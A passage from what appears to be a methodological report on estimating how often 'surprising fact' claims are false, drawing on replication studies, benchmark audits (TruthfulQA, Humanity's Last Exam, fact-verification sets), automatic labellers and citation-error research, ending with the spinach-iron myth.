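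The two results are compatible. The interval gives plausible values for the relationship, assuming one exists. The Bayes factor compares a model that includes the relationship with a simpler one that doesn't, and it also depends on how the first model distributes probability over possible values before the data are considered. Giving weight to many values that fit badly reduces support for that model, and with 100 studies, an effect of this size was not enough to make up for the reduction. The analysis was also exploratory, and it uses the same replications as the correlation of −0.244, so it and the correlation count as a single piece of evidence.

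Dougherty and Horne cite two further studies in which effects that people considered unlikely beforehand replicated less often. *Pandora's Box* also reports that experts asked to predict replication results predicted them well. If experts can predict which findings will fail to replicate, their disbelief is evidence against a claim, and a dataset builder shouldn't dismiss it as a lack of imagination.

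Less direct measures of surprise give less clear results. Prominent journals favor novelty, and their papers received slightly higher surprise ratings. In a larger set of 190 replications, of which 80 succeeded, Dougherty and Horne found that papers from journals with more citations per article tended to replicate less often, but the Bayes factor was again inconclusive. They found no relationship between a paper's own citations and whether it replicated. *Pandora's Box* describes a study of three replication projects in which the papers that failed to replicate were cited more. The samples differ, and the disagreement leaves it unclear whether being highly cited is a reason to doubt a finding.

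It is also unclear what people find surprising when they call a psychology experiment surprising. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* argues that the theory is usually unsurprising and that reviewers are impressed that the method worked at all. For example, they may expect a person's mood to affect their choices but be astonished that a faint smell is enough to change the mood. If a dataset builder extracts only the general statement, the claim may surprise nobody, but the odd method may be the part most likely to fail.

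The SCORE data could provide a much better test because they cover more fields and more recent papers, but Tyner and colleagues did not examine which features of a study predicted success. For now, it is reasonable to expect findings that surprise specialists to fail more often than average, but not to estimate the difference precisely.

### Medicine and the news

Medical findings start with laboratory work on cells and animals. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. They completed only 50, from 23 papers, because of missing details, unavailable materials and technical problems. Each experiment could measure several effects, such as a drug's influence on tumour size and on survival.

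Of the 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numbers, 42 (43 percent) replicated with a statistically significant result in the same direction. The interval around that rate is wide, from 25 to 62 percent, because many effects came from the same few papers. The researchers would have expected about 87 percent if the new results had been consistent with the old. The typical effect was 85 percent smaller than in the original experiment. Other definitions of success gave rates from 79 percent, when the new result only had to point the same way, to 18 percent, when the original effect had to fall within the replication's confidence interval.

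Original reports of no effect replicated more often, in 11 of 15 cases. This may matter to dataset builders who want surprising negative claims, such as that a popular remedy does nothing. But a report of no effect is easier to replicate, because a replication too small to detect an effect also counts as a success.

Drug companies have reported worse results. Errington and colleagues cite replication success rates of 25 percent at Bayer and 11 percent at Amgen, but the companies released very little about the studies that failed to replicate or how they had tested them. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the original findings were wrong or the replications were poorly done, so neither figure is a suitable estimate of p.

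Clinical claims can also fail after doctors have acted on them for years. In what researchers call a medical reversal, a better trial finds that an established practice works no better than the care it replaced, or than doing nothing. Calculating an error rate from a count of reversals requires a denominator. Using all practices in use would count the untested ones as effective, while using only retested practices may make the rate too high, since researchers have more reason to retest practices they doubt. Dataset builders can therefore use a reversal to exclude a particular claim, but not to estimate how many of the remaining claims are false.

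News coverage adds another selection step. Suppose half of a journal's new findings are true, and reporters cover the false ones twice as often because they are more surprising. Two-thirds of the findings in the news would then be false. Replication rates for journals don't account for this step, so applying them to headlines could give much too high an estimate of how many are true.

### Popular facts and their half-life

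People sometimes speak of the half-life of facts, the time it takes for half of what a field accepts to be overturned or replaced. The term comes from radioactive decay, in which each atom has the same chance of decaying every year, but claims vary in how likely they are to be overturned or replaced. For example, a proof about shared birthdays may last forever, while a claim about which building is the tallest becomes outdated when someone builds a taller one.

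The BBC quiz show *QI*, which specialises in surprising facts and penalises obvious wrong answers, has estimated how many of its own facts turn out to be wrong. According to British Comedy Guide's *Series K, Episode 7*, an episode from October 2013 included an estimate that 7 percent of the show's facts would be untrue within a year. It also showed a graph on which 60 percent of the facts in the first series, then ten years old, were "perhaps" wrong. A review in *Radio Times* omitted the "perhaps" and gave 60 percent as the share "now thought untrue".

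The show gave no method for either number. If 7 percent of the surviving facts failed every year, half would be gone after about nine and a half years, and 52 percent after ten. That is fairly close to the 60 percent on the graph and to a saying from the same episode, that half of what medical students learn will be considered untrue in 10 to 20 years. The producers may have started from a rule of thumb like this rather than a count, but that is only a guess.

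The corrections that British Comedy Guide lists are more informative than the percentages. The show said that nobody knows how to tell a lobster's age, but scientists later found that they could count rings in its eye stalks. It gave 710 as the largest number of legs on a millipede, but somebody later found one with 750. Both claims may have been true when the show made them, and including a date would have kept them true. The show also said that giraffes may have evolved long necks in order to fight each other. Zoologists have abandoned that explanation, and if they are right, it was already wrong when the show gave it.

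The show's count of Earth's moons changed partly because of new observations, but mostly because the total depends on what counts as a moon. The show gave the number as two in the first series, then as one or five, and by 2013 as about 18,000, counting small objects that Earth's gravity captures temporarily. A single half-life combines all these cases, but a claim is a label error at the time of certification only if it was false then.

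*QI* also found that it had marked correct answers as wrong, and it awarded Alan Davies, a regular contestant, more than 700 points for those he had given over the years. A collection of surprising facts can easily include this kind of mistake, because its makers look for cases where the obvious answer is wrong.

A list of mistakes is not enough to give an error rate. In the 1960s, for example, Harvey Einbinder published a 390-page book about the errors in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but it doesn't show what share of the entries were wrong. To estimate that share, an auditor would have to draw entries at random and check each one, including those that looked fine.

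### Choosing a rate

The table gives failures instead of successes because failures are closer to what a dataset builder worries about. In the replication rows, a failure is a result that was not significant in the original direction, with two exceptions. Dougherty and Horne relied on the verdicts of the original replication projects, and *Pandora's Box* does not specify the test for its economics and general science figures.

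| Source | What was tested | Failures | Rated for surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyner and colleagues, by claim | Positive claims in the social and behavioural sciences, 2009–2018 | 123 of 274 (45%) | No |
| Tyner and colleagues, by paper | The same claims, with each paper counted once | 83.2 of 164 (51%) | No |
| Open Science Collaboration | Positive results from three psychology journals, 2008 | 62 of 97 (64%) | Yes |
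| Dougherty and Horne | Studies from eight psychology projects, including the previous row | 110 of 190 (58%) | Only in part |
| *Pandora's Box* | Economics studies | 7 of 18 (39%) | No |
| *Pandora's Box* | Studies from *Nature* and *Science* | 8 of 21 (38%) | No |
| Errington and colleagues | Positive effects in laboratory cancer research, 2010–2012 | 55 of 97 (57%) | No |
| *QI* | Facts from the first series | "Perhaps" 60%, no count | No |

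SCORE's figure for claims is the best starting point for a pool of single published findings in the social sciences. It covers the most fields, its sample began with a random draw, and its unit is the claim, as in a dataset. If the dataset takes only one claim from each paper, the figure for papers is a better fit.

If we treat the replicated claims as true and the rest as false, the starting odds that a claim is true are 151 to 123, or about 1.2 to 1. If a check passes 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, about 4 percent of the claims it accepts will be false. That share rises to about 8 percent if surprising findings have half the starting odds, which is roughly what Dougherty and Horne's estimate implies for one extra unit of surprise. To reduce it to 1 percent, the check would have to be about 80 times as likely to pass a true claim as a false one, or about 160 times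 with the halved odds. These figures are rough because some failed claims are true and some replicated ones are false. They also apply to findings with a single published study, and a claim that has already held up in several independent replications starts with much better odds.

The replication rates don't apply to claims that someone can prove, look up or measure directly, because no replication project sampled such claims.

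## How did existing benchmarks check their answers, and how many were wrong?

Replication rates apply to findings taken straight from journals, but a dataset builder can also take surprising truths from an existing benchmark, where someone has already done some checking. How far to trust the benchmark's labels depends on how its builders established each answer and what later checkers found.

Published error rates for benchmarks often count wrong answers, ambiguous questions and disputed answers together. An answer is wrong if the evidence contradicts it on any reasonable reading of the question. A question is ambiguous if reasonable readings of it lead to different answers, or if it leaves out something a reader needs to choose between them. An answer is disputed if a checker disagreed with it and nobody has settled who was right.

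Only the wrong answers certainly count towards the label error rate, e. An ambiguous item doesn't belong in a set of certified truths either, because a detector that flags it may have read it the other way. The builder can often fix such an item by rewording it. A disputed answer needs more work before anyone can say whether the answer is wrong, the item is ambiguous, or neither.

### Answers with a source chosen by the author

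Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. For each question, they also wrote true and false reference answers and cited a source, such as a Wikipedia page. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly over several attempts, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, without testing them on the model. Discarding questions that a model answers correctly tends to concentrate label errors, so the 437 may have a higher error rate, but the published disagreement rates combine both groups.

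Two outside researchers tested the answers in 2021. One of them, the validator, saw 100 random questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and picked the one they judged true. The validator disagreed with the answer key on 7 percent of the questions. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 percent.

Even without sampling error, 7 percent would not be the label error rate. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is true, the key marks the false one as true in a share e of the questions, and the validator picks the true answer with probability v, whatever the key. The share of questions on which the validator and the key disagree, d, is then

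d = e × v + (1 − e) × (1 − v)

If the validator never makes a mistake, a disagreement rate d of 7 percent means that the key's error rate e is also 7 percent. If the validator is right 97 percent of the time, e is about 4 percent, and if it is right 93 percent of the time, the key may contain no errors. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outside researchers made some mistakes, for example because they had too little time.

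The rate could also be too low. A validator who has to choose between two answers may agree with the key even when both answers are false or the question is ambiguous. The formula also assumes that the validator's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, which is unlikely if the validator used the same Wikipedia page the key was based on.

The other outside researcher answered 250 random questions, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question. Lin and colleagues marked 6 percent of these answers as false. Because they had also written the answer key, an error in the key could look like a participant's mistake. Both rates therefore measure disputed answers, without separating the wrong ones from the ambiguous ones.

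The labels were criticised again in 2025, when someone wrote online that many questions were badly labelled. Owain Evans, one of the benchmark's creators, replied that the critic had given only one example. He agreed that it was unclear how to label that question and said that TruthfulQA, like almost all such benchmarks, contains mistakes. The critic accepted the point about evidence but objected to the sources, about 60 percent of which were Wikipedia pages. The critic considered Wikipedia good enough for a question like what happens to an earthworm cut in half, but not for questions about politics, conspiracy theories or facts that change.

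The exchange produced no error rate, but one of the critic's examples shows a weakness. One question asks what happened to the singer Avril Lavigne, and the reference answer is that nothing in particular happened. The question targets a conspiracy theory that a double replaced her. If she were seriously injured tomorrow, the answer would become false, but the theory would be no more plausible. The claim that a double did not replace her would still be true.

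The creators have also revised the multiple-choice version, because a model could do well on the original by picking the odd one out. The original listed one correct answer among several false ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. The new version pairs each correct answer with a single false one of similar length and format. Models score about the same on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on the trick. The revision makes guessing harder, but it was not an audit of whether the answers are true.

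### Expert questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed explanation for each question. The question had to have one clear answer that experts in the field accept and that a quick internet search would not find. Contributors could draw on unpublished research.

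These rules make the answers hard to check. A reviewer can't confirm an answer by searching if nobody can find it that way, and an answer from unpublished research may have no source except the contributor. Someone building a dataset of surprising truths would instead want claims that people and models get wrong but that anyone can confirm once they know where to look.

Before any person reviewed a question, several leading models tried to answer it, and it went forward only if they failed. For multiple choice, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this test, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributor improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best ones. Scale AI, which organised the exam with the Center for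 AI Safety, reports 3,000 questions at the first public release. The paper's total, after a period of public review, is 2,500, and the University of Sydney (2026) gives the same number for the version published in *Nature* in January 2026.

The two rounds of review were not very thorough. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Contributors were also competing for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that models could not answer. The screen for questions that models failed would have let many of the contributors' honest mistakes through.

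FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited part of the exam in 2025. It used one of its agents and independent experts to compare the answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, and supported about 50 percent. About 20 percent were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation.

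The Decoder describes these answers as incorrect or misleading, but when an answer conflicts with a published paper, the paper may be wrong instead. Replication projects show that this is a real possibility. The company also had a stake in the result, since it noticed the errors while testing its own agent on the exam. The 29 percent is best read as the share of answers that are disputed, many of which are probably wrong.

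For certification, the share of supported answers matters more. Accepting every answer that the literature does not contradict would keep about 70 percent of these questions, but requiring published support would keep only about half.

A disagreement about snakeflies, a small group of predatory insects, shows how hard it can be to classify an answer. One side argued that there could be no record of a snakefly feeding on species in New Zealand because nobody had found one there. But an encyclopedia of insects reports that people introduced snakeflies to the country around 1900 and that the insects did not become established. The premise that nobody had found one there is probably false as worded, although it may still be true that nobody recorded what the insects ate.

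The exam's maintainers responded with their own review, which put the rate at about 18 percent for a health-focused subset. Phan and colleagues describe such figures as disagreement among experts, not as errors. Much of the gap between the maintainers' rate and FutureHouse's 29 percent seems to come from the counting rule. When the maintainers counted every question to which even one expert objected, their rate rose to 25 percent. The two reviews also covered different questions, and FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature while the maintainers looked for experts who disagreed.

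Neither rate applies to the whole exam. Many of its questions are in mathematics, where a reviewer can check a proof without searching for studies, so the error rate there could be quite different. FutureHouse has vetted and released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, which is a safer source of claims than the full exam.

Errors in the answer key also affect the exam's measure of hallucination. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer and treated confident wrong answers as a sign of hallucination. For every model, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. When the key is wrong, a confident correct answer unfairly widens this gap. Such errors could explain part of the overconfidence but not most of it, because no model in the paper matched the key on more than about 13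 percent of questions. Even if 29 percent of all the keys were wrong and a model had answered every one of those questions correctly, its true accuracy would have been only about 42 percent.

### Answers that readers voted for

*ReFACT* tests whether models can find false statements in scientific explanations. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) took the true explanations from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum for science questions. They selected questions with a score of at least 4 from readers' votes, took the highest-scoring answer to each, and kept answers of 500 to 1,000 characters. This gave 10,282 question-answer pairs.

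A language model then created a false version of each answer by negating a sentence or replacing a term. Human annotators saw the question, the original answer and the altered one. They kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, it contradicted scientific consensus and its false passage was correctly marked. About 57 percent of the altered answers passed, and the final dataset has 1,001 items.

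These criteria apply to the altered answer, and Wang and colleagues give no error rate for the original answers. The annotators would have caught some errors indirectly, because the negation of a false sentence might be true, and an annotator who noticed this would reject the item. But a typical answer has more than 130 words, and only a small part of it is altered. An error anywhere else would remain in an answer labelled true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may contain inaccuracies from the forum.

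In their own example, an answer about immortality includes the claim that curing cancer is a prerequisite for living forever, which is speculation that no source could settle. The altered version changes "DNA" to "RNA" in a statement that a cell's DNA is occasionally copied incorrectly. But cells also make mistakes when they produce RNA, so a biologist might not call the altered sentence false.

The annotators often disagreed. When three of them judged the same 100 altered answers, pairs of them agreed on an average of 73 percent. If each had accepted 57 percent of the answers at random, they would have agreed on about 51 percent.

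Votes are a particularly weak way to certify counterintuitive claims, because the voters may share the misconception. Moderators and expert contributors reduce this risk, but a high score still partly measures how convincing an answer sounds to people who asked because they did not know.

The missing error rate makes the detectors' results hard to interpret. If the test contained equal numbers of original and altered answers, which fits the published scores, GPT-4o flagged about a third of the originals and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B flagged about 55 percent. Some of these flags may have been correct, since one imprecise sentence in a 130-word explanation is enough to justify a flag.

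Short answers are easier to check. SimpleQA has 4,326 curated questions with answers of one to three words, and Wang and colleagues class it as human-verified. A checker has to confirm only one fact per question, and the builder can turn each question and answer into a single claim.

### Labels that people assigned from a document

Other benchmarks give annotators a document and ask whether it supports a statement. Developers use these datasets to test fact verifiers, which are models that do the same job automatically. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 of them. The researchers had already discarded about 42 percent of their initial sample because a language model judged the statements unverifiable or ambiguous on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't identify what "this" is. They also removed statements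 copied almost word for word from the document.

The researchers used language models to find suspicious labels, then inspected 344 items themselves, with two people judging each. They found 117 wrong labels, or 6.7 percent of the full set, and 159 ambiguous items, or 9.1 percent. In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong and the original label was right. Nobody inspected the remaining 1,405 items, so both percentages are minimums.

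The work was slow and difficult. Each item took about four minutes on average, and the two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of the items. They went back over many of the disagreements to separate careless mistakes from real ambiguity.

The ambiguous items fall into several groups:

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
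| Language | 30% | A key term has more than one meaning |
| Background knowledge | 20% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement 1,000 |
| Other | 3% | |

A builder could prevent many of these problems by rewording the claim to include full names, defined terms and an explicit margin for rounding. Leaving less room for disagreement is especially important for surprising claims, because a reader who doubts a claim has a reason to look for an interpretation that makes it false.

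Seo and colleagues divided the items into two datasets. ClearFacts contains the 1,590 unambiguous items, with the 117 wrong labels corrected. GrayFacts contains the 159 ambiguous ones with their original labels.

Most of the corrections must have changed a label from "unsupported" to "supported", because the original set had about 870 items labelled as supported and ClearFacts has 897, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous items. At most 48 corrections can have gone the other way, so the audit found errors in no more than about 5.5 percent of the original "supported" labels. For a builder who wants to borrow only the "supported" statements, this is a better estimate than 6.7 percent, but it still isn't e, because a document can support a false statement.

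Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the verifiers. Seo and colleagues scored each verifier by macro F1, which averages its performance on supported and unsupported statements, where 100 is perfect.

| Verifier | Original set | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
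| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Every model scored higher on the cleaned data, but MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, gained the least and fell from second place to fifth. It had beaten o1, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, under the original labels, but scored more than four points below it after the cleaning.

The method may exaggerate this change. The researchers inspected only items on which a large general-purpose model disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's verdict. They excluded from the ranking the four models that helped find the errors, but o1 and the others may judge items in similar ways. The researchers would have missed any wrong label that all four large models accepted, even if MiniCheck disagreed with it.

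Selection also helps explain the strange results on GrayFacts. There o1 scored 9.4, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and MiniCheck scored 30.9, where random guessing would score near 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the labeling of unclear cases differs between the source datasets. But an item could enter GrayFacts only if a large model's answer had differed from its label, so similar models were bound to do badly. A low score on this set therefore doesn't show that a model handles ambiguity poorly.

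### Labels from an automatic comparison

Developers who test detectors on a model's own answers usually label those answers by automatically comparing them with a benchmark's stored answers. Errors in the stored answers can carry over into the new labels, and the comparison introduces more.

Valjakka and colleagues measured the second kind of error using their 900 human-labelled answers to questions from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. The annotator accepted 499 answers and rejected 401. The researchers tested language models as judges, along with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and an entailment model, which predicts whether one text logically follows from another.

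The table shows their published counts, summed over the three models that wrote the answers. The last column is the share of accepted answers that the human annotator rejected. This share would be e if a builder used the accepted answers as a set of true statements and the human labels were right.

| Automatic labeller | Criterion | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
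|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 of 499 | 4 of 401 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 255 | 15 | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 58 | 66 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 216 | 108 | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 26 | 260 | 35% |
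| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 63 | 195 | 31% |
| Entailment model | Strict entailment | 468 | 6 | 16% |

Asking GPT-5.4 for correctness instead of faithfulness cut its total errors from 385 to 123. The correctness instructions were also longer, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether length explained the drop. They gave GPT-5-mini a detailed version of the faithfulness instructions and a short version of the correctness instructions, and found that only the criterion mattered, not the length.

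The same change made every judge in the table accept more wrong answers. The correctness criterion is clearly better for most judges if a benchmark needs both true and false statements. The faithfulness criterion gives cleaner labels for a set of certified truths, but GPT-5.4 would reject three-quarters of the true answers under it. It would tend to reject those that add detail to the reference, so the remaining truths would be plainer and probably less surprising.

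The entailment model flagged 94 percent of the correct answers, probably because it was given the short reference without the question, and the word "Paris" alone doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France. ROUGE-L accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, since a false answer can repeat most of the reference's words.

The ROUGE-L result also depends on the cut-off score used to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. The cut-offs that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, because full-sentence answers share few words with a reference of one or two words. Valjakka and colleagues note that published tests of detectors have used cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5. Those cut-offs would have flagged more of the correct answers among these 900 as hallucinated.

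These percentages are rates of disagreement with one annotator. The two human annotators differed on nearly 10 percent of the answers they both labelled, so a judge with an apparent error rate of 10 percent may be doing about as well as a second person. The annotators looked at the reference answer first and consulted outside sources only when they could not decide from it. If the reference was wrong, the annotator and the judge could easily have agreed on the same false answer.

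### Comparing the rates

| Items checked | Original basis for the label | Wrong | Ambiguous | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 100 questions | Author's answer and a cited source | Not separated | Not separated | 7% |
| TruthfulQA, 250 questions | The same | Not separated | Not separated | 6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 321 chemistry and biology questions | Contributor's answer and expert review | Not settled | About 20% "nuanced" | 29% |
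| Humanity's Last Exam, health-focused subset | The same | Not settled | Not separated | 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification datasets | Annotators' reading of a document | At least 6.7% | At least 9.1% | None left |
| ReFACT, original answers | Readers' votes on a moderated forum | No rate | No rate | No rate |
| 470 answers accepted by GPT-5.4 as correct | Comparison with a stored answer | Not separated | Not separated | 10% |

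Only the fact-verification audit counts wrong labels separately, and there "wrong" means that the label misstates what the document supports. The other rates measure how often someone objected, which depends heavily on how many people checked and how many of them had to agree.

A dataset builder can still use these rates as starting odds for borrowed claims. If every disputed answer is counted as false, the odds that a TruthfulQA answer is true are 93 to 7. If a new check passes 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, about 0.4 percent of the TruthfulQA answers it accepts would be false. The odds for the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam are 71 to 29, so about 2 percent of the accepted answers would be false, or 5 percent if only answers with published support are counted as true. For single findings from social science journals, the figure would be about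 4 percent.

These results assume that the new check uses different evidence, and doesn't just reread the Wikipedia page that TruthfulQA cites.

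## When does a primary source settle a claim?

To find different evidence for a borrowed claim, a builder usually has to check what the benchmark's cited page relied on. A primary source presents the evidence first-hand, and what it can settle depends on which of the four kinds of claim the builder is checking.

| Kind of claim | Primary source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
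| Provable | A complete proof or calculation | The claim itself, once a competent reader has checked every step | Whether the item includes the proof's assumptions |
| Recorded | The statute, charter, register or transcript | The wording of the document and anything the document itself brought about | Whether the document is genuine, in force and accurate about events |
| Measured | A report with the value, units, method and margin of error | What the instruments showed for those samples | Whether other samples and laboratories give the same value |
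| Generalised from samples | The study, with its methods and data | What the researchers observed in their sample | Whether the finding holds for anyone else |

Some records settle a claim because they create the fact. A law that bans something makes it illegal, so a dataset builder who has an authentic copy of the law in force on the relevant date needs no further evidence. Records of events are weaker evidence because the writer may have been mistaken or lying. A court transcript, for example, is excellent evidence of what a witness said but much weaker evidence that it was true.

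A study of 300 patients records what happened to those 300, but the claim that a drug works covers everyone who might take it, so reading the paper more carefully can't settle that claim.

A paper may be wrong about its own patients. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* describes how researchers at Duke University reported patterns of gene activity that seemed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. When the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to reconstruct the analysis from the raw data, they found that a spreadsheet had probably slipped by a row, which matched genes with the wrong measurements, and that the labels for patients who did and didn't respond to treatment were reversed. The journals retracted several papers. Before the retractions, a dataset builder could have quoted one of these papers accurately and still had no good evidence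 for the claim.

### The steps of the check

1. Trace the claim to its origin. Follow each citation until a document presents evidence of its own. If the trail ends at a document with neither evidence nor a source, the claim fails the check.
2. Find the exact passage, including any headings, footnotes and units that affect its meaning.
3. Compare the passage with the dataset's wording. The population, place, date and units should match, and the item shouldn't be more confident than the source.
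4. Look for confirmation from someone who didn't rely on the same source.
5. Look for corrections, retractions and published criticism.
6. Archive the passage with enough of its surroundings for another person to repeat the comparison, and note the edition and the date of the check.

Tracing a claim to its source can be enough to reject it. William H. Stewart, a former US surgeon general, was famous for supposedly declaring that medicine had conquered infectious disease. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traced the remark to people who had described a speech from memory more than two decades later, without a transcript. A publication then attached an incorrect citation, which later authors repeated. The article concludes that Stewart never made the remark, although many of his contemporaries held that view. A dataset builder could therefore have mistaken good evidence that the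 view was common for evidence that Stewart had expressed it.

The exact passage matters, as a table in *Dietetic Notes* (1908) shows. The table lists spinach at 40 milligrams of iron per 100 grams, but its introduction states that the figures are for dried food. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so it contains only about 4 milligrams per 100 grams. If a builder archives the line for spinach without the introduction, nobody who checks the archive later will notice that the figure is for dried spinach.

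Corrections are easy to overlook because they usually appear separately, after other people have copied the original. *Correction* (Stubbendorff, Borgström Bolmsjö and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "Yes" and "No" headings in a table about iron deficiency among Swedish teenage girls had moved. Anyone who used the original table could have attributed a figure for girls with a deficiency to those without one.

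Critics get less attention than the claims they criticise. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that authors prefer to cite studies with positive evidence, which helps discredited ideas survive in the literature. A builder who reads only the papers that cite a claim may miss its refutation, so searching directly for criticism is worthwhile.

### Citations that don't support the claim

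Researchers call it a quotation error when a cited source doesn't support the statement attached to it, even if the statement isn't a word-for-word quotation. In a major error, the source contradicts the statement or is irrelevant to it. For example, medical authors claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error doesn't undermine the main point, as when an article referred to 42 patients but its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

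Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that compared medical articles with the sources they cited. They estimated an error rate of 25.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 19.5 to 32.4, and a major error rate of 11.9 percent. Some studies also counted citing a review instead of the original research as an error. Without those cases, the total error rate fell to 21.5 percent.

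Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), looks more encouraging. It covered 46 studies and 32,074 quotations, and estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong (interval 14.1 to 20.0), including 8.0 percent with major errors.

Most of the drop comes from a change in the denominator. The first review mostly divided errors by references, while the update divides them by quotations, whose number the researchers estimated where a study hadn't reported it. An article cites each reference about 1.56 times on average, so one with 100 references and 25 errors would have an error rate of 25 percent by the old method and 16 percent (25/156) by the new one. The original 28 studies give 17.0 percent when recalculated by the new method, and the researchers found no improvement since the 1980s.

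The new figure may be too low. In the 24 studies for which the researchers didn't have to estimate the number of quotations, the error rate was 21.5 percent. Results also vary so much that another study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017), which also counted by quotation, found 14.5 percent. Outside medicine, *Telephone Games* cites an analysis which found that 9.5 percent of 3,347 claims in psychology articles completely mischaracterised the research they cited.

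A major error rate of 8 percent means that about one citation in twelve gives the claim no real support. This rate differs from the label error rate, e, because a claim may be true despite a bad citation, or false because the accurately cited study is wrong. Citation errors can accumulate when authors cite one another instead of the original. If each retelling has an independent 8 percent chance of seriously distorting the claim, about 78 percent of claims (0.92³) will still be intact after three retellings.

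Authors misreport some papers far more often than average. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* examined citations of a 2020 paper on folic acid in food and the risk of certain birth defects, and classed 70 percent as inaccurate. In 21 cases, the citing authors gave an incorrect or opposite finding. The inaccuracy rate for 19 other papers from the same laboratory was 12.3 percent. The laboratory was judging citations of its own work and may have been strict, but that alone wouldn't explain such a large difference between its papers.

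Baethge and Jergas found slightly fewer errors in journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often other articles cite them, but the relationship was too weak for a journal's prestige to replace reading the source. They also left out studies of quotations on the web, so their figures may underestimate errors on websites that collect amazing facts.

### Many copies of one source

According to a popular story, spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. A German chemist supposedly overstated its iron content tenfold in the nineteenth century, and nobody noticed until the 1930s, which is why the cartoon sailor Popeye ate it for strength. The story sounds ideal for a dataset of surprising truths because it corrects a common belief and has many sources.

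In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye*, Sutton (2010) describes looking for evidence for the decimal error story, which he had just told in a lecture. He had taken it from a BBC web page, which gave no source. An article in *The Guardian* linked to an Indiana University site, which also gave none, and Wikipedia cited the BBC page. The oldest version he could find was a humorous 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* by the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin. Hamblin had cited nothing for the decimal error, and when Sutton asked him, he couldn't remember where he had read about it.

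Academics had also repeated the story. Lusk, in *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?*, quotes a sentence from a 1995 article in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* that presents the decimal error as fact and cites only Hamblin. That sentence prompted Ole Bjørn Rekdal to investigate for *Academic Urban Legends* (2014). According to The Scholarly Kitchen's summary of his argument (2014), the correction contains as many mistakes and unsupported statements as the myth it was supposed to replace. Inside Higher Ed also reports that there is no evidence the decimal error happened.

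Rekdal's abstract refers to a decimal error that "appears to have misled millions". The article goes on to reject that story, but some readers seem to have read only the abstract. Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, lists Reddit posts that present the article as an account of how the error fooled generations of researchers.

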